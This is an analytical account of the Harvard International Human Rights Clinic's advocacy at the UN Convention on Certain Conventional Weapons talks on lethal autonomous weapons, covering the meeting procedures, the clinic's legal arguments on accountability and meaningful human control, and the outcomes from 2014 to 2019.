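# The Harvard human rights clinic at the UN talks on killer robots in Geneva

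## The clinic, the convention and how advocacy works in Geneva

The International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School is a teaching programme in which law students work on real cases and campaigns under supervision. Since 2014 it has taken part in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons systems, which select and engage targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call these weapons "killer robots" or "fully autonomous weapons", while diplomats use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The clinic wants a binding treaty on them. It works mostly with Human Rights Watch, a non-governmental organisation that investigates abuses around the world. Most of this work is done through Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer who holds posts at both organisations.

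The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States adopted it in 1980 to limit weapons that strike indiscriminately or injure excessively. *Geneva Talks on Autonomous Weapons*, by the foundation ICT4Peace, mentions landmines and blinding lasers as examples.

### The convention and its meetings

The main text of the CCW bans no weapon. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls it a "framework convention" with five protocols, each a binding agreement on one kind of weapon. Protocol I covers fragments that X-rays cannot detect, Protocol II mines and booby traps, Protocol III incendiary weapons, Protocol IV blinding lasers and Protocol V explosive remnants of war. A CCW treaty on autonomous weapons would be a sixth protocol. Supporters of a ban often cite Protocol IV, because states prohibited blinding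 lasers in 1995, before armies had used them. At the first meeting on autonomous weapons, in 2014, Ecuador called Protocol IV an excellent example. The Czech Republic replied that autonomous weapons were nothing like blinding lasers, since nobody yet knew what there was to regulate.

The convention has 128 states parties, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In many other forums a majority vote can settle a dispute, even one about procedure, but Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, points out that the CCW has no such remedy. In November 2026 two annual meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, ended without an agenda because Russia withheld its consent. Løvold's newsletter comes from Lex International,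 a group that campaigns for new law on these weapons, which helps explain its annoyed tone, but the consensus rule itself is not in dispute.

A meeting's powers depend on its type. At an informal meeting of experts, states hear from outside specialists and exchange views but make no decisions. The chair then takes personal responsibility for writing a report, which states do not endorse.

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is more formal. Despite the name, it is open to every state party, states outside the convention, international organisations and non-governmental organisations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group works to a mandate and adopts its report by consensus, but it can only make recommendations.

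Mandates come from the annual Meeting of High Contracting Parties (the convention's term for states that have joined) or from a Review Conference, held about every five years. A Review Conference has a committee that considers proposals for additional protocols, as its chair explained at a preparatory meeting transcribed by the United Nations (2026). For this reason the International Committee of the Red Cross, in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026), treated that year's Review Conference as the moment to launch negotiations. Even if advocates get the wording they want in every paragraph of a GGE report, there will be no treaty unless the states parties then agree to negotiate one.

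### The talks from 2013 to 2026

On 15 November 2013 the annual meeting agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. States held three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference created the GGE, which first met on 13–17 November 2017 and has met every year since. The annual meeting of 2019 endorsed non-binding guiding principles that the group had drawn up, and the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, agreed that the group should continue.

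The 2023 annual meeting gave the GGE a more specific task. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". From 2024 the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, worked on this through a "rolling text", a draft he revised from session to session. Reaching Critical Will's *2026 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* lists GGE sessions on 2–6 March and 31 August–4 September 2026, and the Seventh Review Conference on 16–20 November. That conference ran into Saturday and extended the talks to 2028.

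### The clinic and its partners

The clinic's partnership with Human Rights Watch on this subject goes back to "Losing Humanity", a report of November 2012. In *Report on Activities* (2014), her account of that year's meeting and the fullest source on the early work, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch describes "Losing Humanity" as the first in-depth report on fully autonomous weapons by a non-profit organisation. Speaker biographies in *Transparency is Not Enough* (2016), from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Wareham then coordinated, credit the report with starting the international debate, but they name no one outside the campaign who thinks so.

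"Losing Humanity" probably helped get the question discussed, but it would be too much to say that it produced the CCW's mandate. The CCW took up the subject a year after the report came out. In between, on 30 May 2013, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on lethal autonomous robots to the Human Rights Council. In that debate France, the United Kingdom, the United States and others asked for the CCW to deal with the topic, and France chaired the annual CCW meeting that took it up.

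Docherty held posts at both the clinic and Human Rights Watch. At the clinic she was a senior clinical instructor in 2014, and by April 2018 she was directing its new Armed Conflict and Civilian Protection Initiative. Throughout these years she was also a senior researcher in Human Rights Watch's Arms Division. She wrote the two organizations' publications on killer robots with students' help. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an ally of both, has credited these publications inconsistently. A biography in its *Human Interaction and Control of Weapons Systems* (2018) attributes them to Human Rights Watch. Its *Ethical Concerns Over Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2018), published four months later, calls them "joint publications", which is more accurate.

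The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that began in 2013 to seek a pre-emptive ban on these weapons. Human Rights Watch co-founded it, and by December 2016 it had more than 60 member groups. The clinic's people worked in Geneva mostly through the coalition, which supplied the rooms, the programme and the delegation.

### One session: May 2014

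The informal meeting of 13–16 May 2014 was the first multilateral meeting devoted to killer robots, and 86 governments attended. The clinic and Human Rights Watch prepared two publications for it. They released "Shaking the Foundations", a report on human rights law, the day before the meeting opened. "Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots", a paper they released during the meeting, answered 12 arguments against a ban.

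The report gave journalists something to write about before any diplomat had spoken, and Wareham's press list includes a CBS headline from 12 May on the threat to basic human rights. The paper was presumably more useful during the talks, to delegates who had just heard one of the 12 objections and wanted a reply.

According to a post by the International Human Rights Clinic, students Evelyn Kachaje, Joseph Klingler and Yukti Choudhary helped Docherty draft the paper, and Kachaje and Klingler attended the talks. The campaign identified both as Human Rights Watch interns from Harvard Law School in the delegation list it gave to the UN.

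Docherty spoke at the first of the campaign's four lunchtime side events, which are briefings that outside groups hold in the same building while the official meeting is in recess. The programme from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) lists her on Tuesday's 90-minute panel, "The Need for New International Law", with speakers from Amnesty International and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Delegates who attended heard the campaign's legal case a day before the official legal session began. Wareham reports the campaign's own count of more than 100 delegates at each of the four events.

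The official legal panel met on Wednesday afternoon. None of its three speakers thought the weapons were inherently illegal. On Thursday morning, Docherty spoke in plenary for Human Rights Watch. She told delegates that other legal experts disagreed with the panel, and she called new law "the best solution". Human Rights Watch spoke again later that morning about accountability.

Kachaje and Klingler took notes at the meeting, as did Docherty, Wareham and a team from Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament project of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Wareham drew on all of these notes for the campaign's record of the meeting, which came out that September. The UN also posted recordings and texts of what delegates had said. The chair's four-page official account mostly attributed views to "many" or "some" delegations, while Wareham's annex goes country by country, which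 makes it more useful to anyone preparing to lobby a particular government.

Much of the advocacy took place outside the formal meetings. Campaign representatives met the chair, Ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France, on 3 December 2013, less than three weeks after the mandate, and campaigners talked to diplomats throughout the week of the session. Few governments had a policy yet, so there was room to persuade them. China remarked on the last day that many were still working one out. Of the 26 states that spoke that morning, 14 acknowledged civil society, the UN's term for non-governmental groups. This suggests that the groups were welcome, but it does not show whether their advocacy changed any state's position.

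### How the form varied later

The clinic continued to publish reports just before meetings. "Mind the Gap", a joint report on accountability, came out in Geneva on 9 April 2015, shortly before that year's experts meeting (the press release is on the International Human Rights Clinic's archive page, *Killer Robots*). Another joint report, "Crunch Time on Killer Robots", preceded the 2021 Review Conference.

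The side events changed with the official agenda. On 14 April 2016, while delegates were stuck on definitions, Docherty joined two professors to discuss how meaningful human control might supply a definition. Meaningful human control requires people to make the decisions to select and attack targets, with enough information and power to intervene. On 14 December 2016, during the Fifth Review Conference, she joined a Red Cross adviser and a Geneva Academy researcher on a panel about the limits of existing law, according to Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2016).

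The 2018 panels included speakers from further outside the movement. Paul Scharre, who had led the team that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, was the guest on 11 April. On 28 August, Docherty appeared with a Google engineer who had helped press the company to give up a military contract.

The pandemic kept Docherty at home in December 2021. In an interview by Foote and Docherty for the clinic, she describes watching UN Web TV from four in the morning until noon for two and a half weeks while lobbying by text message, WhatsApp, email and Zoom. She could not address the room remotely, so a Human Rights Watch representative in Geneva read out the organisation's statement on killer robots and incendiary weapons. A colleague from Mines Action Canada delivered another statement on incendiary weapons, which Docherty had written for eight organisations.

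The clinic's Armed Conflict and Civilian Protection Initiative was still following the talks in 2026. In October, its contributor Sofia Fruet covered the Geneva meetings, along with meetings in Laos and New York, for the wider disarmament community in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet 2026).

### Who speaks for whom, and what the room allows

The clinic is hard to find in the official proceedings of 2014. The only non-governmental bodies to give opening statements were the campaign and eight of its members, which included Human Rights Watch but not the clinic. The delegation list places Docherty under Human Rights Watch, with her Harvard post in brackets.

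A report with both names on it belongs to both the clinic and Human Rights Watch, but a plenary statement belongs to whichever organisation the speaker is representing. In May 2014 Docherty spoke for Human Rights Watch, while Wareham, a Human Rights Watch employee, opened and closed the same week on behalf of the campaign. Docherty's listed affiliation at side events varied. The campaign listed her for both bodies in 2016 and for Human Rights Watch alone on the 2018 programmes. Human Rights Now's *Humanitarian Disarmament Forum 2025* records that Docherty spoke for nearly 100 campaigns at UN headquarters in October 2025.

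Non-governmental groups attend the CCW as observers. In 2014 the campaign had a seat and a nameplate, made statements, asked questions, handed out documents and held side events. Two of its members, Noel Sharkey and Peter Asaro, spoke from the podium as invited experts. Observers can also comment on drafts. On 28 January 2026 the GGE's chair went through his changes to the rolling text with them in an online consultation, which Reaching Critical Will describes in *Chair of Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons holds informal consultations* (2026).

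Observers can neither block consensus nor help to form it, and they need a state party to take up any wording they want. Their ability to speak also rests on long-standing practice, which a state can contest. In November 2026 Russia demanded that observers speak only in one segment at the end of the day, in "a non-politicised manner", and that the whole segment stop if any state party complained. Russia was targeting the European Union, an observer that had used its time to condemn the war in Ukraine, but Løvold notes that the conditions would have covered civil society as well. Ireland called them "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda of the Review Conference in this dispute on 16 November.

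By that Friday, delegates were working on the wording of the new mandate in a closed-door meeting. At that stage, advocates depend on diplomats who will answer their messages.

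## Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a treaty argue that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already covers autonomous weapons. An attack that breaks the rules is unlawful whatever carries it out, so they say a treaty would only repeat duties states already have. These opponents include Russia and the United States, which according to Løvold were still blocking new legal rules in 2026.

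The clinic and Human Rights Watch first responded at length for delegates to the argument that existing law is enough in *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). They replied to 12 objections in *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) and to 16 in its successor, *Making the Case* (2016).

### Distinction, proportionality and weapons reviews

Most of the dispute is about two rules. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm outweighs the anticipated military advantage. In a 2013 article subtitled "A Reply to the Critics", which *Making the Case* quotes, the law professor Michael Schmitt had no doubt that engineers could program a weapon to estimate the likely harm to civilians. He thought a weapon that could robustly assess military advantage was unlikely in the near future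 but possible in theory. He and Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, also argued that the machine need not make the legal judgement, because the people who deploy it do so, earlier than they traditionally would.

The clinic and Human Rights Watch reply that conditions can change after a weapon is launched. The legal test is whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the particular attack. A commander who decides beforehand has only the maker's predictions of how the weapon will react to whatever it meets. The two groups also doubt that a machine could read tone of voice, facial expression and body language well enough to tell a fighter from a civilian or a surrendering soldier.

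The doubt about perception is the weaker of these replies. It is a forecast about technology, and it assumes that programmers must anticipate every scenario, which is a poor description of systems that learn from data. But learned behaviour is also hard to predict, so a more capable machine does not solve the problem for a commander who has to judge an attack in advance.

Schmitt and Thurnher's argument is strongest where little can change between launch and strike. Critics of a ban cite isolated targets in deserts, submarine warfare and the interception of rockets as examples. The clinic and Human Rights Watch more or less concede that some such uses could be lawful, but argue that armies would also use the weapons elsewhere. Defenders of cluster munitions used to say that a force could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert, but armies then used them widely in populated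 areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This objection concerns how armies behave and does not refute the critics' reading of the law.

States that prefer existing law also rely on weapons reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. A review done properly would keep an unlawful robot off the battlefield. In 2016 the United States proposed that CCW states write a non-binding document describing a thorough review process.

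*Making the Case* answers this well. Fewer than 30 states were known to have a review process at the time, some states have not joined the protocol, and no outside body checks the results. Reviews also concern warfare, so they can miss how police might use the same machine. The report adds that no state is known to have dropped a weapon because it failed a review. That point is less persuasive, since the report also criticizes states for keeping their reviews secret, and the public would not know about a weapon rejected in secret.

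The United States also argued, in a working paper for the 2018 talks, that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians, for example through munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves. If that is right, a broad ban could lead to more civilian deaths. The clinic and Human Rights Watch answer that a ban would still allow weapons when a person decides when to fire, and that these can provide much of the same precision.

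The two organisations say that a treaty would spare states from arguing about legality case by case. It could also forbid development and production, which humanitarian law mostly does not cover because it governs use. This second point seems to me the strongest part of their case, since rules on use would not stop an arms race, even if every state followed them, or keep the weapons from a government that ignored them.

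They also expect a ban to stigmatise the weapons so that even states outside the treaty hesitate. The example in the 2013 memorandum is Syria, which had reason to disarm after international criticism of its use of chemical weapons. The example is awkward because Syria used those weapons despite a long-standing stigma against them.

### Who answers for an unlawful killing

The clinic and Human Rights Watch argue in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that these weapons create an accountability gap, meaning that nobody could be held legally responsible for some of the unlawful harm they do. For example, an army might send a fully autonomous weapon into a town to attack enemy fighters, and the weapon might fire on civilians queuing for bread, though nobody intended it to.

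Prosecuting the robot would serve no purpose. A crime requires both a criminal act and a guilty state of mind, and a robot that commits the act still lacks the state of mind. International criminal courts try human beings, and punishment would mean nothing to a machine.

The operator who launched the weapon would be directly responsible if he had sent it out to kill civilians. In the example he did not, and he neither chose the people in the queue nor foresaw that the weapon would choose them. Launching it could still be a crime, but only if doing so in those circumstances amounted to an intention to attack indiscriminately.

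His commander might face a charge under command responsibility, which punishes superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Here the prosecution runs into several problems:

- The doctrine requires a subordinate's crime, and the robot, lacking a guilty mind, has not committed one.
- The commander must have known of the danger or had information alarming enough to call for an inquiry. It is unclear whether an earlier mistake by one robot would count as a warning about every robot of that model.
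- The commander must have been able to act. The weapon may fire too fast for anyone to stop it, or communications may be down, and there is no way to punish it afterwards.

The programmer is further from the event. She would be criminally liable if she had designed the robot to kill civilians, but in most cases not for failing to foresee that it might encounter a bread queue. Even if someone did intend the crime, the operator and the programmer could each blame the other's instructions.

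That leaves a civil suit against the manufacturer, which can bring compensation but not a criminal conviction. *Mind the Gap* examines such suits under US law, on the grounds that victims who fail in such a litigious country would probably fail elsewhere. A US contractor is immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them and the contractor did not hide any danger it knew of. Contractors are also immune from claims arising from combat. After the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, the courts barred the passengers' heirs from suing either the government or the maker of the air-defence system.

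Even without immunity, the victims would have to prove a defect. The deaths alone would not prove one, because humanitarian law allows some incidental civilian deaths and the robot might have worked as designed.

Critics of a ban think this view is too pessimistic. *Making the Case* quotes Schmitt and Thurnher as arguing that a person can be responsible for a weapon's actions without controlling the particular engagement. The clinic's own publications describe some cases in which someone could be held responsible. According to the 2013 memorandum, a commander who recklessly deployed a robot that he knew would endanger civilians could be culpable. So could one who ignored clear warnings from earlier attacks and had the means to prevent another. A manufacturer that concealed a known danger would lose its immunity as a contractor, and it would be fairly easy to hold the state that used the weapon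 responsible.

The remaining gap is in personal liability for harm that nobody intended or had enough warning to prevent. This is narrower than the report's subtitle, "The Lack of Accountability for Killer Robots", suggests. Whether the gap is new depends on what the robot is compared with. If an ordinary missile malfunctions and kills civilians, there may also be no criminal to convict. But if a soldier deliberately shoots people in a queue, the soldier is guilty even when the commander knew nothing. The clinic and Human Rights Watch say that the robot takes over the soldier's choice of target but not the soldier's liability, and I think they are right that missiles offer no exact parallel.

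The part of the argument about civil liability is less specific to robots. The Vincennes had a human crew and the families still could not sue, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave that obstacle in place for every other weapon.

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two law professors who oppose a ban, accept that there may be nobody to blame but question how much that matters. They would not give up a real reduction in battlefield harm to preserve the principle that a human must always be accountable. The clinic and Human Rights Watch answer that accountability deters future crimes and recognises victims, and that the law requires it. A ban would at least simplify the bread-queue case, because using the weapon would itself be a violation.

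### Whether to wait, and the example of blinding lasers

Those who would rather wait say that nobody knows how the technology will develop, and that it may make targeting more precise. Russia made a similar argument in a 2017 working paper for the talks. It said that the main problem in the discussion was the lack of working samples, and that earlier preventive bans were a poor guide to such a broad and poorly understood class of weapons.

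In reply, the clinic and Human Rights Watch invoke the precautionary principle. As worded in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, the principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They argue in the 2013 memorandum that autonomous weapons fit this description, because armies will be reluctant to give up what they have already paid for. They also argue that development would proceed by trial and error, and that some of the errors would harm civilians.

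The principle requires a low-cost remedy, and the memorandum's argument that a treaty would be one is weak. It covers the cost of negotiating and running a treaty and the savings on weapons that states would not buy, but omits the harm that concerns opponents, the loss of civilians whom more precise weapons might have spared.

In *Precedent for Preemption*, written for delegates in November 2015, the clinic and Human Rights Watch cite the CCW's own ban on blinding lasers as proof that states can act early. The Red Cross convened experts on these lasers between 1989 and 1991, and later warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and that large-scale manufacture and export were about to begin. States disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited the weapon, much as they now disagree about robots. Sweden thought it did but still wanted a protocol, because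 a general principle does not settle whether a particular new weapon is legal.

Governments also worried about losing useful lasers. The United States, which had invested in blinding lasers, agreed on condition that it could keep lasers for targeting and range-finding. The protocol bans only lasers designed to blind permanently, and armies have continued to use lasers to guide weapons.

In the memorandum, the clinic and Human Rights Watch acknowledge that autonomous weapons differ from blinding lasers. Blinding lasers were a specific kind of weapon with a particularly cruel effect and would not have transformed warfare, while autonomous weapons are a broad class that might. The two groups conclude that this difference makes a ban more urgent.

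Within weeks the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that the laser ban makes a ban on autonomous weapons less likely. She drew on her own study of past weapons bans and a similar one by Sean Watts. Bans tend to succeed when a weapon is ineffective or replaceable, its effects are well understood, the ban is narrow and violations are easy to detect. Blinding lasers fitted these conditions well, since armies knew what they were giving up and could often use temporary dazzlers instead. Crootof found that only one of her dozen factors, the engagement of civil society, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. She also disputed that such a ban would be pre-emptive, because she believed some of these weapons were already in use.

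I find this objection hard to answer on the clinic's terms. *Precedent for Preemption* explains why states should want a ban, while Crootof asks whether the states that have the weapons would give them up. Pointing to the weapons' greater danger does nothing to persuade a government that also sees a greater advantage in them. The history does support two smaller claims, that general rules can leave a new weapon's legality unsettled and that a ban can spare related technology. Crootof also wanted to go beyond existing law, with a new framework convention and protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation, and she backed the memorandum's call for a formal expert group.

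### What meaningful human control requires

The clinic and Human Rights Watch proposed that a treaty use meaningful human control to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. They defended the proposal in an April 2016 memorandum, *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*. Under this standard, a person must control a weapon's "critical functions", the diplomats' term for selecting and engaging targets, in each individual attack. Approving an overall operation and then leaving the targets to the machine is not enough.

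They say such a rule would keep human judgement in decisions about distinction and proportionality, and would leave someone to prosecute when an attack was unlawful. In the bread-queue case, an operator who had to choose the target would be answerable for the choice.

No arms treaty uses the phrase, so the memorandum cites rules that reflect the idea. A Hague convention of 1907 banned unanchored sea mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off but allows those that a soldier detonates by remote control. The 1997 treaty is probably the best precedent, because under it much the same explosive is lawful or unlawful depending on whether a person decides when it goes off.

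Biological and chemical weapons are less comparable to autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly condemned them in 1969 partly because their effects are often uncontrollable, but that problem comes from how the agent spreads after someone has chosen a target.

Other branches of law use control to decide who is liable. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had armed, trained and financed the contra rebels in Nicaragua but lacked "effective control" of the operations in which they broke the law, and so was not responsible for those acts. The memorandum treats this as a model for linking control to responsibility. The case also shows how a party can escape responsibility by not exercising control, which the clinic fears will happen with autonomous weapons. Environmental law comes closer to the positive duty the clinic wants, since the UN Convention on the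 Law of the Sea obliges states to control marine pollution.

The common objection to "meaningful human control" is that the term is vague. The Czech Republic agreed that decisions to kill must remain under such control and said the challenge was to establish what that would entail. Japan asked for in-depth discussions. The memorandum acknowledges that states will need a clear, shared definition, but it does not say how long an operator must have to decide or how large an area one decision may cover.

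In *Making the Case* the two organisations reply that disarmament negotiators usually settle definitions last. States committed to banning cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians" well before they agreed which munitions those were. This fairly answers anyone who wants a finished definition before talks begin.

The clinic's argument does less to resolve the dispute with the United States and Israel, which preferred the phrase "appropriate human judgment". Israel said no further requirement was needed because people already exercise such judgment when they design, test and deploy a weapon. The 2016 memorandum treats this phrase and "meaningful human control" as aiming at much the same idea, except that control is more likely to include the power to reverse a machine's decision. That seems to understate the difference, because the clinic wanted a human decision in each attack,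 while Israel was counting decisions made beforehand. A weapon could therefore meet Israel's standard without meeting the clinic's.

Still, supporters of a ban had reason to like the term "meaningful human control". Speaking for Human Rights Watch, Docherty (2018) said in *Banning 'Killer Robots'* that requiring such control was effectively the same as prohibiting weapons without it. A government that opposed a ban could draw the same conclusion.

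### Conscience, dignity and human rights

The Martens Clause gives the clinic's moral objections a legal basis. Diplomats wrote it into the Hague Convention of 1899 because they could not foresee later weapons. In cases that no treaty covers, it protects people through custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The clinic and Human Rights Watch had used the clause since "Losing Humanity" in 2012, and in August 2018 they published a 46-page report on it, "Heed the Call". According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Fail Key Moral, Legal Test* (2018), the report concludes that fully autonomous weapons would violate the clause.

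On humanity, the clinic and Human Rights Watch argue that a machine without compassion or ethical judgement cannot treat people humanely or respect their lives and dignity. Critics point out that a robot also lacks the fear, anger and hunger that can lead soldiers to commit crimes. The two groups accept that this has some merit, but think the human reluctance to kill protects civilians more, and note that troops ordered to fire on their own people sometimes refuse.

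The evidence on public conscience varies in quality. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, 68 per cent of those who had a view opposed the move towards these weapons, and opposition among active-duty military personnel was 73 per cent. An international survey in 2015 found 56 per cent opposed, but its 1,002 respondents came from 54 countries, fewer than 19 per country on average. "Heed the Call" relies more on the views of experts, religious leaders and governments. Human Rights Watch counted 26 states in favour of a pre-emptive ban by July 2018.

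Opponents say that the clause is only a failsafe for gaps in the law, and that gaps are rare. The clinic and Human Rights Watch answer that there is a gap, because no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Lawyers also disagree about whether, when the clause applies, humanity and conscience are independent standards that can make a weapon unlawful or only guides to interpreting existing rules. If they are only guides, the clause could support a new treaty without showing that the weapons are already illegal. Under either reading, a delegate who thinks that the rules of distinction and proportionality already cover autonomous weapons will see no gap for the clause to fill.

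Human rights law avoids this difficulty because it also applies in peacetime. In *Shaking the Foundations*, their 2014 report, the clinic and Human Rights Watch looked at what might happen if police used such weapons against criminals or protesters. As they restate the argument in *Making the Case*, police may kill only when necessary to protect life, as a last resort and in proportion to the threat. A machine that misjudged any of these conditions could kill arbitrarily and violate the right to life. If nobody could then be prosecuted, the victim's family would also lose their right to a remedy.

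They add that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes, so letting it decide to kill offends human dignity. Better sensors would not answer this objection. It does not apply to bullets, which also understand nothing, because a person chooses where to aim them.

In April 2025 the two organisations extended their case in "A Hazard to Human Rights" to cover the rights to peaceful assembly and privacy and the principle of non-discrimination. Fear of an armed machine may keep a protester at home even if the machine never fires, and developing and using such machines may depend on mass surveillance. The CCW is an awkward place to raise either problem because its protocols deal with weapons in armed conflict.

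## How the clinic judged the meetings of 2014 to 2019

### Hopes for a short process, 2014 and 2015

On the opening day of the May 2014 meeting, Human Rights Watch told delegates it was "a great day for the CCW". The organisation hoped the week would start a consensus that people must control each decision to kill. It also wanted states to return in November and set up a formal GGE that would meet for several weeks, with the aim of negotiating a ban.

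A week after the talks ended, Docherty (2014) called them "productive and positive" in *Taking on 'Killer Robots'*. The legal forum Just Security published the article and the clinic reposted it, so it is the closest thing to a verdict from the clinic itself. Docherty saw agreement emerging in four areas. Support for further talks was broad, and a significant number of countries had ethical objections to letting a machine decide when to take a life. Many insisted on meaningful human control, and delegates often brought up human rights law as well as humanitarian law.

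She also described two disputes, over whether existing humanitarian law was enough and over whether to act at once or wait to see how the technology developed. These mattered more for a treaty than the four points of agreement, because a government could accept all four and still oppose new law. Only five countries had called for a ban.

Docherty warned that the meetings could turn into a "talk shop". To avoid this, she asked for three to four weeks of formal GGE meetings in 2015, on the understanding that they would lead towards a new protocol, and for national moratoria in the meantime. Wareham records that in November 2014 the states parties agreed instead to another informal meeting, lasting five days.

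That meeting took place on 13–17 April 2015. In *Mind the Gap*, the clinic and Human Rights Watch had again asked states to prohibit the development, production and use of the weapons (Common Dreams, 2015). Steve Goose, the arms director of Human Rights Watch, spoke of "a very good week" of talks in his *Statement to Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Side Event* and noted that two-thirds of states' opening statements had referred to the need for human control in some form.

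Goose equated meaningful human control with a ban, as Docherty did three years later, but most of the states using such language did not. Wareham counts 18 of the 32 countries in the opening debate as interested in the concept, but only eight countries had backed a ban by the end of the week. France thought the concept "too vague".

For the next stage, Goose advised delegates, "don't go slow and don't aim low". He proposed that states hold three to four weeks of GGE meetings in 2016, decide at that December's Review Conference to negotiate a protocol, and finish it one or two years later. He said CCW states had made progress on an issue only when they gave it that much meeting time in a single year.

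On 13 November 2015 the annual meeting agreed to five more days of informal talks. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in *More talks in 2016 but little ambition* (2015), was glad that no country had tried to block the talks but complained of the CCW's "usual 'go slow and aim low' approach". The one improvement it saw was that the next meeting could recommend further work to the Review Conference. Earlier that day the chair had told campaigners to leave an informal consultation because the United Kingdom objected to their presence. No other state supported the British request, and Mexico said afterwards in plenary that the incident set no precedent.

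### The expert group, 2016 to 2018

In their memorandum for the April 2016 meeting, the clinic and Human Rights Watch called on states to ban weapons that lack meaningful human control. The 94 countries that attended agreed only to recommend that the Review Conference "may decide to establish" a GGE. The chair, Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany, presented "appropriate human involvement" as a middle way between "control" and "judgment". Wareham calls the phrase awkward and the recommendations unambitious, since the new group would only have to produce "options". The campaign supported a GGE, "but not at any cost".

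On 9 December, before the Review Conference, Human Rights Watch (2016) asked states to create the group and have it work towards a prohibition. In *Talks to Explore 'Killer Robots' Ban*, Abramson (2017) reports that Russia had called formal discussions premature but did not block consensus on 16 December. Goose welcomed "an important step" and added that there was "no time to lose". The Human Rights Watch (2016) statement also described the decision as a major step toward negotiations for a ban.

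The advocates now had the formal group they had wanted since 2014, but not the commitment to negotiate that was supposed to come with it. The group's task was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, states deliberately kept the mandate broad because they still had very different views of the problem after three years of informal talks. The campaign based its optimism on earlier groups of governmental experts, which had led states to negotiate draft protocols, as Wareham pointed out in the 2017 *Statement to the UN General Assembly First Committee*.

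When Wareham gave that statement, on 10 October 2017, the group had not yet met. States had planned two sessions for the year, but the first was cancelled because several states had not paid their dues to the convention. Brazil did not pay until the end of September. Wareham called 2017 "a lost year thus far" and asked for at least four weeks of meetings in 2018 to prepare for negotiations on a protocol.

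The group finally met for five days in November 2017. Its chair, Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, said delegates had discussed new laws, a code of conduct and a process for reviewing technology. The South China Morning Post reported that human rights groups complained governments were moving too slowly to keep up with artificial intelligence. Governments then scheduled two one-week sessions for 2018 at their annual meeting.

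After the April 2018 session the campaign reported "significant convergence" on the need to negotiate new law. Its own figures support a weaker claim. Wareham lists at least 32 states that wanted to negotiate, and 84 attended the session, though African states and the Non-Aligned Movement made joint statements on behalf of more. The 26 states then in favour of a ban included China, which told the campaign that it supported banning the use of the weapons but not their development or production. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected negotiations, and under the consensus rule any one of them could prevent a treaty in the CCW. But virtually every state that spoke agreed that some human control was necessary.

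In the August *Statement by Human Rights Watch to the Convention on Conventional Weapons*, Docherty told delegates that after five years of describing the problems it was "time to move on and take action". She asked for a mandate to negotiate in 2019, with at least four weeks of meetings so that states could finish within the year.

The session ended at 1.15 on Saturday morning with a single recommendation, to continue under the existing mandate. According to UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots*, Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed work on any new measure, even a non-binding political declaration. UNA-UK, a member of the campaign, said civil society and a majority of states were disappointed.

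In November the annual meeting gave the group seven days for 2019, three fewer than the year before. In *This cannot be kicked down the road any further*, Ray Acheson (2019) blames Russia alone for the cut. Acheson wrote the piece for Reaching Critical Will, which belongs to the campaign.

| Year of meetings | What advocates asked for | Who asked | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Three to four weeks of GGE meetings | Docherty | Five informal days |
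| 2016 | Three to four weeks of GGE meetings | Goose, for Human Rights Watch | Five informal days |
| 2017 | A formal GGE | Human Rights Watch | Two weeks of GGE meetings, one of which took place |
| 2018 | At least four weeks of GGE meetings | Wareham, for the campaign | Two weeks of GGE meetings |
| 2019 | At least four weeks of treaty negotiations | Docherty, for Human Rights Watch | Seven days of GGE meetings, without negotiations |

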